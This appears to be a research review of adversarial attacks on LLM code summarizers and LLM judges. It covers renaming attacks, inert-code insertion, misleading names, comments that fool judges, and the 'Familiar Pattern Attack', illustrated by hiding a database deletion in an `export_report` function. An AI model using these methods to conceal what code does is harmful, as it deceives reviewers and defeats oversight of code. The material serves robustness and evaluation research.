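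A more detailed checklist can lower clean accuracy. If it required the file format and the names of all three columns, most one-sentence summaries would fail before any attack, leaving few programs for measuring ASR. For an attacker who wants to hide the deletion, only that item matters. Researchers could select the programs whose original summaries mention the target behaviour and count how many summaries omit it after the attack.

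### Changing the behaviour to see if the summary changes

*Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual test by changing what a program does and checking whether the summary changed with it. The two tests complement each other, because a model that describes only a function's general purpose could have a low ASR while missing most of what the code does.

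In one study, researchers asked a model to explain each program in plain English, made one small change to the code, and asked again in a new session at a temperature of zero. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if that person could tell from them what had changed. The researchers rejected BLEU because two correct descriptions may share few words. They also considered having a model rebuild the program from its summary and testing the result, but errors in the rebuilt program could hide a one-character change.

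The main comparison used 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each:

| Type of change | Equivalent in `export_report` | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | Remove the deletion | 46% | 76% |
| Operator changed | Delete rows newer than 30 days | 44% | 88% |
| Value changed | Delete rows older than 3 days | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 changes | | 49.3% | 85.3% |

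GPT-5.2 did much better, but its summaries still missed 22 of the 150 changes. Twelve of those were changes to whole statements, such as adding or removing a delete operation. Each row covers only 50 changes, so the order of the three types is uncertain. In a separate test with 324 changes, GPT-4 showed no significant difference between the types.

That separate test used 12 programs written mostly by GPT-4, and the results depended heavily on the program's size and structure. GPT-4's summaries reflected 76.5% of the changes to single functions but 17.3% of the changes to programs that run several tasks at once. Two people labelled these results independently and agreed on 96.6% of them. The team did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, so its 85.3% applies only to short code.

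Some of the misses were summaries that were true but too general to reveal the change. Others described the original program. In one case, the team removed the line that advances a counter in a sorting function, and GPT-4's summary still described the counter as advancing. In another, the original program printed customers' wallet balances. The changed version printed their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4's summary still described wallet balances. A study of attacks should count the two kinds of miss separately, because a summary that was vague before the attack has not been steered.

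GPT-5.2 labeled the change a mistake in more than 48% of the cases it detected. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may be detecting departures from standard algorithms. If so, it could do worse on `export_report`, because no standard version exists and deleting old records after an export looks reasonable.

### How well judges agree with people

Khatib and colleagues used people because they wanted reliable verdicts, but reading hundreds of summaries takes time. Crupi and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of people and LLM judges covered here. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three ratings per summary. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

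| Agreement on content adequacy | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Among the human raters | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and the median human rating | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and the median human rating | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The three CodeLlama judges scored below zero. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell to 0.52 for Java and 0.55 for Python when it was given the same detailed instructions as the people.

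Those models are old, and newer judges may do better. Farjana and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 and Claude 4 judged summaries and a third model settled disagreements. The study found correlations with human scores of 0.59 to 0.84. They also describe a small study of 25 C and C++ functions. GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial, but only 72% of the time on whether it was sufficient, which is closer to the question of whether something is missing.

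Good agreement on ordinary summaries does not show that a judge will notice one missing deletion. An ASR depends on two error rates that a correlation does not reveal. Let $a$ be the true ASR, $s$ the share of steered summaries that the judge marks as wrong, and $f$ the share of correct summaries that it also marks as wrong. If the researchers chose the originally correct summaries without error, then

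$$\text{measured ASR} = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose the true ASR is 40% and the judge's false positive rate $f$ is 5%. If the judge flags 90% of the steered summaries, the measured ASR is 39%. If the attack also misleads the judge, so that it flags only 30% of them, the measured ASR falls to 15%. An attack that works on both models can therefore look weaker than one that works only on the summarizer.

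*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) takes several verdicts on each summary and uses the majority. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the verdicts share.

### Attacks that also mislead the judge

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text in a program can mislead LLM judges that decide whether the program correctly solves a given task. Comments that described the wrong task made GPT-4o reject more correct programs, lowering its accuracy on them by 22 to 27 percentage points in four languages. A comment that said "correct code" made it accept more wrong programs, lowering its accuracy on those by 9 to 12 points.

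Asking the judge to write test cases first helped only partly. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python programs, it reduced the damage that false task descriptions did on correct programs from 10.8 points to 3.3. But the effect of the "correct code" comment on those programs hardly changed, and the judge's accuracy on unmodified correct programs fell from 79.7% to 63.8%.

Moon and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their judges assessed programs, not summaries. But a judge that reads the attacked program to assess a summary will also read the comment that misled the summarizer. If that comment describes a deletion as a backup and the summary repeats the claim, the judge may treat their agreement as evidence that the summary is correct.

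The judge is less likely to be misled by the attacker's edits if it never sees them. It can read the original program instead, or only the checklist, because the original and edited programs behave identically. It may then need an instruction to ignore renamed variables that the summary mentions.

The summary can still contain the attacker's words, which may influence an LLM judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites work in which adding short phrases to a text raised the score a judge gave it. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), a defensive prompt warning a judge of search results made it harder to fool but also moved its ratings further from those of people.

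A judge's verdict can also depend on how researchers present the question. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers to coding tasks. Adding distracting text to the prompt, without changing the answers, cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. They recommend swapping the order of the answers and reporting how much such cues change the verdicts. Researchers who show a judge the summaries from before and after an attack should do the same, without saying which is which.

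### What a study should report

Researchers should settle on a scoring rule before running the attack and report it in full, including any threshold, keyword list or checklist. They should use the same rule to measure clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the results of any benign control. They should also count omissions, fabrications and refusals separately.

A study that uses an LLM as the judge should report the model, its prompt, whether it was given the original or the attacked code, and how often its verdict changes when it is rerun on the same summary. People should label a random sample of the attacked summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that the study can report $s$ and $f$. A sample of ordinary summaries can't replace this one, because the attack may change the judge's error rates. If the judge catches about 80% of steered summaries, a sample with roughly 60 steered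 summaries will estimate that share to within 10 percentage points.

Publishing the summaries along with the scores would let other researchers apply a different rule to the same attack.

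## Changing names and adding code that does nothing

An attacker who renames things or adds inert code has to decide where to edit the program and what to put in each place. Srikant and colleagues treat these decisions as separate problems. They call a place where one particular edit is possible a "site". Their attack can replace the name of a local variable, a parameter or an object's field, rewrite a true-or-false value, or insert a print statement or a piece of dead code.

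The function `export_report` has four names an attacker could change (`db`, `path`, `rows` and `f`) and seven gaps where a new line could go, for a total of 11 sites. If the attacker can put any of 10,000 words at a site, there are 110,000 ways to make one edit and 5.5 billion ways to make two. Trying them all is impractical, so the attacker needs a way to search.

Some of these edits can change how a program behaves. Renaming a parameter breaks any caller that passes it by name, and a print statement adds a line to the program's output. Srikant and colleagues count both as behaviour-preserving. That is reasonable for a function on its own, but an attacker working in a real codebase would have to check the surrounding code.

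### Searching with the model's weights

An attacker with white-box access can treat the search as an optimization problem. Let $P_i$ be the token at site $i$, and $u_i$ the token that might replace it. A switch $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits the site and 0 otherwise. The edited program $P'$ is then

$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u$$

At most $k$ switches can be on, and each $u_i$ must be exactly one token from the vocabulary. If a variable appears several times, all its appearances change together. The attacker looks for

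$$\max_{z,\,u}\ \ell(M(P'), y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

where $y$ is the correct name and $\ell$ is the model's loss, which grows as the model gives $y$ a lower probability. Srikant and colleagues write this as minimizing an attack loss, which comes to the same thing. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong name could instead minimize the loss for that name.

The quickest way to solve such a problem is normally to follow the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in the input. Tokens are discrete, so a variable cannot be 10% `records` and 90% `rows` in a real program, but the attack temporarily allows such blends. The model can process them because it converts tokens to vectors, and it can take a weighted average of several vectors as input. The attack adjusts the weights by following the gradient and moves them back within the constraints after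 each step. Finally, it treats the weights as probabilities and draws a real program from them.

Even with blends, the loss turned out to be jagged. The model learned from whole tokens, so there was probably little to make its loss change evenly across the blends between them. On a jagged surface, the slope at one point is a poor guide to what lies a short distance away. Srikant and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its average over randomly shifted inputs:

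$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z,u)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\tau}\left[\ell(z+\mu\xi,\ u+\mu\tau)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ and $\tau$ are random shifts, and $\mu$ keeps them small. The researchers set $\mu$ to 0.01, averaged 10 samples each time, and shifted only the token weights to save computation.

Their results on a small network that predicts Python function names show how much each part of the method contributes:

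| Sites | Tokens | ASR, one edit | ASR, five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Optimized | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Optimized | Optimized | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Optimized | Optimized, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

These ASRs count each wrong word in a predicted name separately. With one edit, choosing the token well raised the ASR by about 20 percentage points, also choosing the site well added 3 points, and smoothing added another 7. The choice of token therefore mattered more than the choice of site, at least for this network.

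### Searching with only the model's answers

An attacker without the weights can try edits and keep the ones that make the summary worse. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, describe an attack of this kind called ACCENT, which only renames things. It works in five steps:

1. It collects all the names that programmers defined in a large set of programs.
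2. For each name in the target program, it finds the five most similar names that the program does not already use. Similarity comes from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. For `rows`, the candidates might include `records` and `lines`.
3. It tries each candidate in the program, requests a new summary, and keeps the candidate that lowers the BLEU score most.
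4. It ranks the program's names by multiplying that drop by a measure of how closely each name relates to the program as a whole.
5. It replaces the top two or three names everywhere they appear.

ACCENT replaces each one-letter name with a different letter chosen at random. It needs a correct summary to calculate BLEU, but attackers usually know what their own code does and could write one.

In one example, ACCENT changed the function name `remove` to `delete` and the variable `index` to `index1`. Before the change, the model summarized the function as removing a member with the specified name from an object. Afterward, its summary was "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)".

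The models in this study came from the generation before LLMs. On Java functions, their BLEU scores were as follows:

| Model | Original code | Random renaming | ACCENT, up to two renames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 | 24.34 | 13.08 |
| Transformer | 44.58 | 27.38 | 13.23 |
| CSCG | 42.39 | 23.55 | 8.85 |
| Rencos | 44.00 | – | 40.68 |

Allowing a third rename lowered the Transformer's score only from 13.23 to 13.14. Rencos was far more robust than the others, probably because it looks up similar functions and uses them to write the summary. The edits also worked as transfer attacks, and those built against the LSTM lowered the Transformer's score to 19.10.

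Random renaming alone lowered the Transformer's score by 17 points, compared with 31 for ACCENT. This is a much larger effect than the 0% that Srikant and colleagues found for random edits, but random renaming is a rough control here because only about 31% of the randomly renamed Java programs compiled.

Zhou and colleagues also report a "success rate" of 70.32% for ACCENT on the Transformer. They multiply the relative fall in BLEU by the share of edited programs that compile, so this figure is not an ASR. All of ACCENT's edited programs compiled, so the figure means that the average BLEU score fell by 70.32%, not that 70.32% of the summaries became wrong.

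ACCENT uses similar names because renaming can make it unclear whether a changed summary is a mistake. Suppose a function called `avg_velocity` divides `distance` by `time`, and an attacker renames the function `density` and its inputs `mass` and `volume`. The calculation is the same, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the new program should have a different comment, so a changed summary would not be a mistake. A reader can learn what the numbers stand for only from the names. A checklist of behaviour avoids the dispute, because "returns the first input divided by the second" is correct for both versions.

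### Which attacks and which names work best

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) tested CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART against five attacks that need only the model's outputs. These models are also older and far smaller than current LLMs. The table gives averages over the three models for summarizing Java functions. An attack succeeded if it reduced BLEU-4 to zero.

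| Attack | What it puts in the program | ASR | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, in up to 100 rounds | 91% | 580 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, starting where a change affects the output most | 65% | 109 |
| ACCENT | Names similar to the originals | 47% | 53 |
| ALERT | Names that a language model predicts from the context | 42% | 664 |
| StyleTransfer | Random changes to statements, including dead code | 17% | 426 |

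The attacks that used random names succeeded most often, but their edited programs were the least like the originals. An attacker who has to get past a human reviewer might prefer ACCENT or ALERT despite their lower ASRs. StyleTransfer adds inert code at random, so its poor result is only weak evidence about inert code with carefully chosen words, such as the print statements that Srikant and colleagues optimized.

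Summarization was the most vulnerable of the study's three tasks, with an average ASR of 52%, compared with 24% for recognizing duplicate code and 23% for detecting vulnerabilities. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule. An attack on the other two tasks has to reverse a yes-or-no answer, while an attack on a summary only has to leave it with no four-word sequence in common with the reference. CodeBERT's average BLEU-4 was 18.75 before any attack, so many of its summaries may have shared few such sequences to begin with.

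The attack's success depended heavily on where the renamed identifiers were. Du and colleagues used MHM to rename up to three identifiers in one part of the program at a time and tested the results on CodeBERT. Editing the method declaration, which contains the function's name and its parameters, gave an ASR of 88.81%. The ASR was 35.14% for names in `for` loops and 27.12% for names in `throw` statements, which signal errors. Renaming just one identifier in the declaration gave 61.32%. These rates come from different sets of programs, since all 4,000 had a declaration but only 462 had a suitable `throw` statement. The declaration did not stand out in the same way on the other tasks, and names in loops mattered more for recognizing duplicate code.

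A function's name often summarizes what the function does, so a model writing a one-sentence description can get much of its answer from the name. In the name-prediction task, the model has to predict the name and never sees it, so an attacker can't mislead the model by changing the name, which may be the most effective edit. ASRs from that task may therefore understate how much renaming can affect a summarizer that reads the whole function, including its name. An attacker can choose any name for a new function, but renaming an existing one also requires updating every call to it.

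Du and colleagues used these findings to build BeamAttack, which starts with the parts of the program that matter most for the task and explores several combinations of names at once. On CodeBERT, it reached an ASR of 51.46% with about 372 queries per program, while ALERT reached 48.58% with 566.

### Using a language model to write the edits

The attacks described so far choose words by calculation or trial and error, but an LLM can write misleading text directly. The team that ran the transfer experiment later tested an attack in which an LLM starts from the opposite of the correct summary and writes print statements to match it. For `export_report`, these might mention importing records.

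With five insertions, readable misinformation had an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.91% on GPT-3.5, far above the transfer attack's 29.49%. On GPT-4, its ASR was 21.94%, only slightly higher than the transfer attack's 21.04%. Readable misinformation is also much easier to produce, because the attacker needs neither a model's weights nor a long search.

Duan and colleagues' attack, STRIKE, has an LLM suggest dead code that looks like a developer's temporary checks, equivalent versions of loops and conditions, and new orders for independent statements. It chooses among these edits, then searches for new identifier names. On summaries by CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, its average ASR was 73.51%, compared with 48.44% for ALERT and 37.26% for BeamAttack, which only rename identifiers.

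Most of STRIKE's success still came from renaming. Its ASR on CodeBERT, averaged over summarization and two other tasks, was 76.95%. This fell to 63.04% without the changes to the program's structure and to 28.89% without the renaming.

STRIKE's result has two weaknesses. An attack again counts as successful when BLEU-4 is zero, a rule that Duan and colleagues acknowledge may not capture changes in meaning. They also did not run the programs in the summarization test. Every successful edit passed automatic checks on the text of the code, but an edit could pass those checks and still change what the program does, in which case a different summary could be correct.

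The two comparisons also give different results for the older attacks. On CodeBERT, with the same dataset and success rule, ALERT's ASR was 48.58% in the study by Du and colleagues and 62.50% in the study by Duan and colleagues. BeamAttack beat ALERT in the study that introduced BeamAttack but did worse than ALERT in the other. A 14-point gap between attacks from different papers may therefore come entirely from the experimental setup.

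### What newer models lose when the names go

Newer and larger models might depend less on names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four LLMs on the same Python code with its original names and with new ones. They renamed the code in four ways:

- neutral placeholders such as `var1`
- strings of characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field such as medicine
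- names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers

GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the team converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score with the original names and, in brackets, the change in points after renaming, with the four methods combined.

| Model | Whole classes | Single methods | Competition programs |
|---|---|---|---|
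| GPT-4o | 87.3 (−28.6) | 65.9 (−21.3) | 73.4 (−3.3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 (−19.8) | 56.0 (−7.9) | 77.5 (+0.7) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 (−15.1) | 55.9 (−6.3) | 87.7 (−5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 (−11.0) | 56.2 (−4.3) | 83.6 (−5.2) |

Le and colleagues put the average fall for single methods at about 9 to 12 points. Across the four models, the fall ranged from 4.3 points for DeepSeek V3 to 21.3 for GPT-4o, with a mean of about 10, or about 6 without GPT-4o. Summaries of whole classes, which group related functions, lost more, between 11 and 29 points.

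These are average marks, not shares of correct summaries, so an ASR cannot be calculated from them. A fall of 10 points could mean that a few summaries became useless or that many became slightly less complete.

The competition programs lost little because they already had few informative names. Their variable names were typically two characters long, compared with about eight in the classes. Their algorithms also tend to be recognizable from structure alone. One short function turns a string into a palindrome by comparing characters from both ends, and the summaries described it correctly whatever its variables were called.

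An example from the classes shows what the lower scores can look like. GPT-4o recognized a program as a Minesweeper game when it had names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After the renaming, its summary described changes to a grid and neighbouring cells line by line. The summary left out the program's purpose but did not describe a different program.

Removing names may therefore be a poor way to hide a particular action. A reviewer reading a line-by-line summary of `export_report` would not see the word "report" but might well learn that the function deletes rows older than 30 days. An attacker who wants to hide the deletion would probably do better to keep the summary general and give the function a reassuring name.

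Le and colleagues report separate scores for the four kinds of renaming on a test in which models had to predict a program's output, but not for summaries. On that test, names that were hard to tell apart often lowered accuracy more than misleading names did. Llama 4 Maverick predicted 80.2% of outputs correctly for competition programs with their original names, 75.5% with misleading names and 56.4% with lookalike names. Predicting an output requires keeping track of which variable is which, and a name can help with that even if its meaning is wrong. Summaries depend more on what names mean, so the ranking may not be the same for them.

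Another of their experiments suggests that a familiar name can lead a model to recall a known program and its answer without working through the code. The team gave programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times with the original names, 5 times with the lookalikes and 3 times with misleading names, though these counts are small.

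### What false names add

An attack that gives a program false names removes the information in the true names and adds misinformation. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by comparing four versions of each of 600 functions: one with the original names, one with similar names, one with placeholders such as `var0`, and one with names from another, randomly chosen function, called the donor. They renamed only identifiers defined inside the code, so the programs should behave as before. The LLMs they tested were mostly older than those in *When Names Disappear*.

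The summaries became less like the reference comments at each stage. GPT-4o mini's ROUGE-L score was 17.81 with the original names, 15.33 with similar names, 14.44 with placeholders and 13.73 with the donor's names. All four LLMs scored lowest with the donor's names, but most of the loss had already occurred with placeholders.

ROUGE-L is a weak test here because developers tend to use the same words in names and comments. A model that no longer sees those words may choose different ones and lose points for a correct summary. Shen and colleagues also shuffled all the tokens of each function at random, which destroys the program. GPT-3.5 still scored 15.04, slightly more than the 14.97 it got for intact programs with placeholders. Since ROUGE-L hardly distinguishes between the two, it cannot show whether a model has understood the code.

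Another test gave much clearer results. The model saw a function with two descriptions, the correct one and the donor's, and had to choose between them, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
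| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, removing the names had almost no effect, while false names lowered scores by 20 to 25 points. The code evidently contained enough information to identify the right description, since the models did so when the names were neutral, but false names still misled them. For GPT-4o mini, the figures imply an ASR of at least 23%, even without a search for effective names.

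Every error was also a choice of the description that matched the false names, because that was the only wrong answer available. The effect was weaker when the models wrote their own summaries. On average, summaries of renamed functions were more similar to the donor's description than to that of an unrelated function, but they were still closest to the correct one. The averages do not show whether most summaries shifted slightly towards the donor's description or a few switched to it completely.

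In one code-completion example, the original program calculated how far numbers lie from their average. With names from the donor program, such as `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 continued it with code that counted even and odd numbers, although the first line still calculated an average.

False names can also distort the measurement of an attack. In a third test, the models had to say whether a description matched a function, much as an LLM judge does. GPT-4o mini accepted 76.5% of correct descriptions when the code had its original names, 59.5% with placeholders and only 39.2% with the donor's names. A judge that read the renamed code could therefore reject many correct summaries and make the attack look more successful than it was. This is another reason to give the judge the original program.

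Shen and colleagues also changed one identifier at a time to see which kind mattered most. The average ROUGE-L score was lowest, at 16.78, when they replaced a function's name, compared with 18.49 for a parameter's name and 19.03 for a local variable's. Function names appeared only 1.1 times per function on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters, so repetition does not explain their influence. The finding agrees with the high ASR for method declarations on CodeBERT, although both studies scored summaries by word overlap.

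Names defined elsewhere are harder to change. In `export_report`, `execute` and `commit` belong to the database library, and the code would fail if an attacker replaced them. An attacker can instead give a library function a new local name and then use that name. Shen and colleagues tested this and found a further small loss for every model. For comparison, they inserted a similar block of dead code without renaming anything. The ROUGE-L score hardly changed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini but fell by 1.1 points for Llama 3 and 2.8 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Extra code can therefore affect some summaries even when it is not designed to mislead.

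False names had much less effect when nearby code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked three LLMs for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in programs where the surrounding operations determined it. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a false name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, they changed only one name in each program, and asking for a variable's type is a narrower question than asking what a whole function does.

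### Average damage and worst-case search

The studies of newer models and the attacks on older ones measure different risks. Le and colleagues and Shen and colleagues applied fixed renaming rules and reported the average result. MHM and STRIKE instead search for the names that do the most damage to each program, so their ASRs reflect the best outcome of many attempts, on much smaller models. The gap between the 91% for MHM and the 23% for GPT-4o mini is therefore weak evidence of how much more robust newer models are.

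One random donor per function misled GPT-4o mini in almost a quarter of cases where it had to choose a description. An attacker who could test several donors and keep the best would do at least as well, so the average is a useful minimum. Repeating the test with 10 donors per function, and counting the functions for which at least one succeeds, would show how much better that attacker would do.

Random donors also produce names that clash with the code. Names from a function that parses web addresses would look out of place around the database commands in `export_report`. A deliberate attacker could call the function `backup_report` and rename `rows` to `snapshot`, names that fit everything the code does except the deletion. But renaming cannot remove the word `DELETE` from the database command, so the model would still have the evidence to report the deletion.

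## Familiar-looking code with a small difference the model overlooks

Bernstein and colleagues introduced the Familiar Pattern Attack, in which the attacker slightly alters a well-known routine and makes another step in the program depend on its result. A model that recognizes the routine tends to assume its usual result and follow the wrong branch. In `export_report`, the attack can leave the `DELETE` command in place and mislead the model about whether that line runs.

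### A vowel check with a letter missing

One of the paper's examples is a function that checks whether a character is a vowel:

```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

If the string that `is_vowel` checks against has no lowercase "u", `is_vowel("u")` returns false, but models tend to answer that it returns true. Another example is a function that finds the *n*th prime number but subtracts 1 before returning it, so the fifth prime comes out as 10 instead of 11.

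Suppose an attacker adds the vowel check to `export_report`, along with a step that encrypts the file only if `is_vowel("u")` is true. The step never runs, but a model that treats the check as a normal vowel check will report that the function encrypts the file, which is a fabrication. To cause an omission, the attacker could make the function delete the old rows only if `is_vowel("u")` is false. The deletion would run every time, but the model would treat it as dead code and might leave it out of the summary.

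The omission is less certain than the fabrication because a model might mention the deletion and add that it never runs. That would give a reviewer a reason to look at it. A vowel check would also look out of place in a function that exports reports, so an attacker who expects human readers needs a routine that plausibly belongs there.

The formal definition starts with a familiar routine $P$ that returns the value $v$ for a fixed input $a$. A small change turns $P$ into $P'$. With $f$ standing for the model's reading of some code, $P'$ is a "deception pattern" if

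$$\text{exec}(P') \neq \text{exec}(P)\quad\text{and}\quad f(P') \approx f(P)$$

The two routines behave differently when run, but the model reads them as the same. The attacker then adds the routine to a program $x$, with a step $t$ that runs only if the routine returns $v$. With $x_P$ standing for the program that contains the unaltered routine and $x_{P'}$ for the one that contains the altered routine, Bernstein and colleagues set three conditions:

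1. $\text{exec}(x_P) \neq \text{exec}(x)$. With the unaltered routine, $t$ would run and change what the program does.
2. $\text{exec}(x_{P'}) = \text{exec}(x)$. With the altered routine, $t$ never runs, so the program behaves as it did originally.
3. $f(x_P) \approx f(x_{P'})$, and neither matches $f(x)$. The model reads both versions the same way, and differently from the original program.

In the encryption example, $a$ is the letter "u", $v$ is true and $t$ is the encryption. The same conditions apply to the hidden deletion if $t$ means skipping the deletion.

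An attacker also wants the change to go unnoticed. The paper gives each change $\Delta$ a penalty $\mathcal{C}(\Delta)$ that is higher for more suspicious-looking changes. It defines $\mathcal{R}_A$ as the share of repeated answers in which the model interprets the edited program differently from the original. As printed, the attacker's goal is to minimize $\mathcal{R}_A + \lambda\,\mathcal{C}(\Delta)$, but this would favour attacks that fail. The intended goal is presumably to maximize $\mathcal{R}_A - \lambda\,\mathcal{C}(\Delta)$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to stealth.

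### How the researchers found working patterns

Bernstein and colleagues built a generator that uses an LLM to write a common algorithm and then make a small change to it. The generator runs both versions to confirm that their outputs differ, and keeps the change if the model still follows the branch that the original algorithm would have taken.

In 1,000 attempts with one change each, the generator found 81 working patterns using textbook algorithms and 88 using routines resembling real projects. It was still finding new patterns at the end of both runs, so a blocklist of known patterns would miss many others. Each candidate cost about one cent, or roughly 12 cents per working pattern, though the paper's estimate is 2 to 5 cents.

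The attack worked much better with some routines than with others. Models often misread altered checks for primes and vowels, but they usually interpreted altered code for approximating π correctly. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that the attack depends on how confidently a model identifies the routine, though they did not test this.

In the paper, an attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows which model the victim uses. The attack is black-box by the usual definition, because the generator needs only the model's answers.

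### Predicting a program's output

In the main experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. An LLM had written 50 of them, covering tasks such as validating data and processing text. They dropped any program whose output the models predicted correctly less than 65% of the time before the attack. They combined each remaining program with the first ten patterns the generator had found, and asked each model about every combination ten times. The models could write out their reasoning before answering.

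Each program had three versions: the original, one with the unaltered routine, and one with the altered routine. The second was a benign control. Its added routine and branch did not change the program's behaviour, so a model that relied on the routine's usual result would still be correct.

| Model | Original code | Unaltered routine (control) | Altered routine | Loss relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
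| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% | 73% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of correct answers, which the paper calls the "success rate". The last column is calculated by dividing the drop from control to attack by the control score. If the baseline is the original code instead of the control, the figures imply ASRs of at least 90% for GPT-4o, 80% for Claude and 74% for Gemini.

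The extra code did little damage on its own. Claude lost 7 percentage points with the control and 67 with the altered routine, so the extra code accounts for about a tenth of that loss. GPT-4o did slightly better with the control than with the original code.

GPT-4o scored low partly because the generator kept only patterns that GPT-4o had misread. The score still shows that a pattern found in one program works in others, because the generator had not used any of the 50 test programs. The researchers did not use Claude or Gemini to choose the patterns, so those models' results are better evidence of how well the attack transfers between models. The table covers thousands of answers per model but only ten patterns, and a different ten could have given noticeably different results.

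The models were not simply confused about which branch to take. If they had been guessing, they would have picked the right one about half the time, and they scored far lower than that. The form of the attack also makes careless arithmetic an unlikely cause. If a step runs only when a routine returns 11, a model that works through the altered routine and makes a slip will usually get some number other than 11, and so still choose the right branch. To choose the wrong one, it has to arrive at exactly the standard answer. (This argument does not apply to the vowel check, which has only one possible wrong answer.)

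A model can pass the control by giving the usual answer without reading the body of the routine. The low scores under attack could therefore come from models that did not check the routine, or from models that checked it, could not follow it and gave the usual answer. Testing the same models on unfamiliar routines of similar length would help to distinguish these two causes.

Other studies have found similar errors without an attacker. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), an LLM wrote tests for an altered version of a standard algorithm without a specification in the prompt. The altered code returned 9, but the LLM's test expected 10, the original algorithm's answer. Some summaries in Khatib and colleagues' mutation tests contained the same kind of error.

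Bernstein and colleagues also translated the patterns by hand into three other programming languages. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Language | Original code | Unaltered routine (control) | Altered routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |
| C | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% |
| Rust | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| Go | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% |

The attack was somewhat weaker outside Python but still cut accuracy by 55 to 60 percentage points compared with the control. Differences of a few points between languages mean little because the baselines are rough. In C, Claude predicted 62.0% of outputs correctly for the original programs and 80.3% with the control, and there is no obvious reason why an extra routine should help.

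### Why names matter less here

False names mislead a model about what code is for, so a model that seems to recognize a prime check might be relying mainly on a name like `is_prime`. To test this, Bernstein and colleagues replaced every identifier in the routines with a random string.

They write that the attack success rate rose "from 11.7% to 18.9%", but these figures appear to be the models' accuracy. An ASR of 11.7% would contradict the main results, and the accompanying figures for the control, 95.2% and 87.6%, are clearly accuracies. Read this way, random names made the attack slightly weaker:

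| Names in the routine | Unaltered routine (control) | Altered routine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2% | 11.7% | 83.5 points |
| Random | 87.6% | 18.9% | 68.7 points |

Names therefore account for about 15 of the 83.5 points, and the rest of the effect remains without them. A loop that tries to divide a number by each smaller number looks like a prime check whatever its variables are called. This is probably also why the competition programs kept most of their summary scores when Le and colleagues changed the names in them.

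The tasks also differ. Summarizing a program often requires describing its purpose, and names may be the only evidence of that. In this experiment, the models had to work out which branch a program takes, and the code contained all the information they needed.

### Summaries of web pages

Predicting an output is only indirect evidence about summaries, but Bernstein and colleagues also had models write summaries. The models received the source code of real web pages and had to summarize the text a browser would display. The researchers presented this test as a defence for website owners who want to stop automated tools from copying their content.

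The researchers kept only pages that a model could reliably summarize unmodified. They then translated the patterns into JavaScript and used them to control a branch containing irrelevant text, such as a pizza recipe. The branch never ran, so a browser never displayed the text. They counted a summary as correct if it described the displayed content and did not mention the planted text.

| Model | Correct with control | Correct under attack | Failures the control explains | Loss relative to control |
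|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 5.6% | 31% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 14.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4% | 15.9% | 47% | 74% |
| Average | 65.5% | 12.0% | 39% | 82% |

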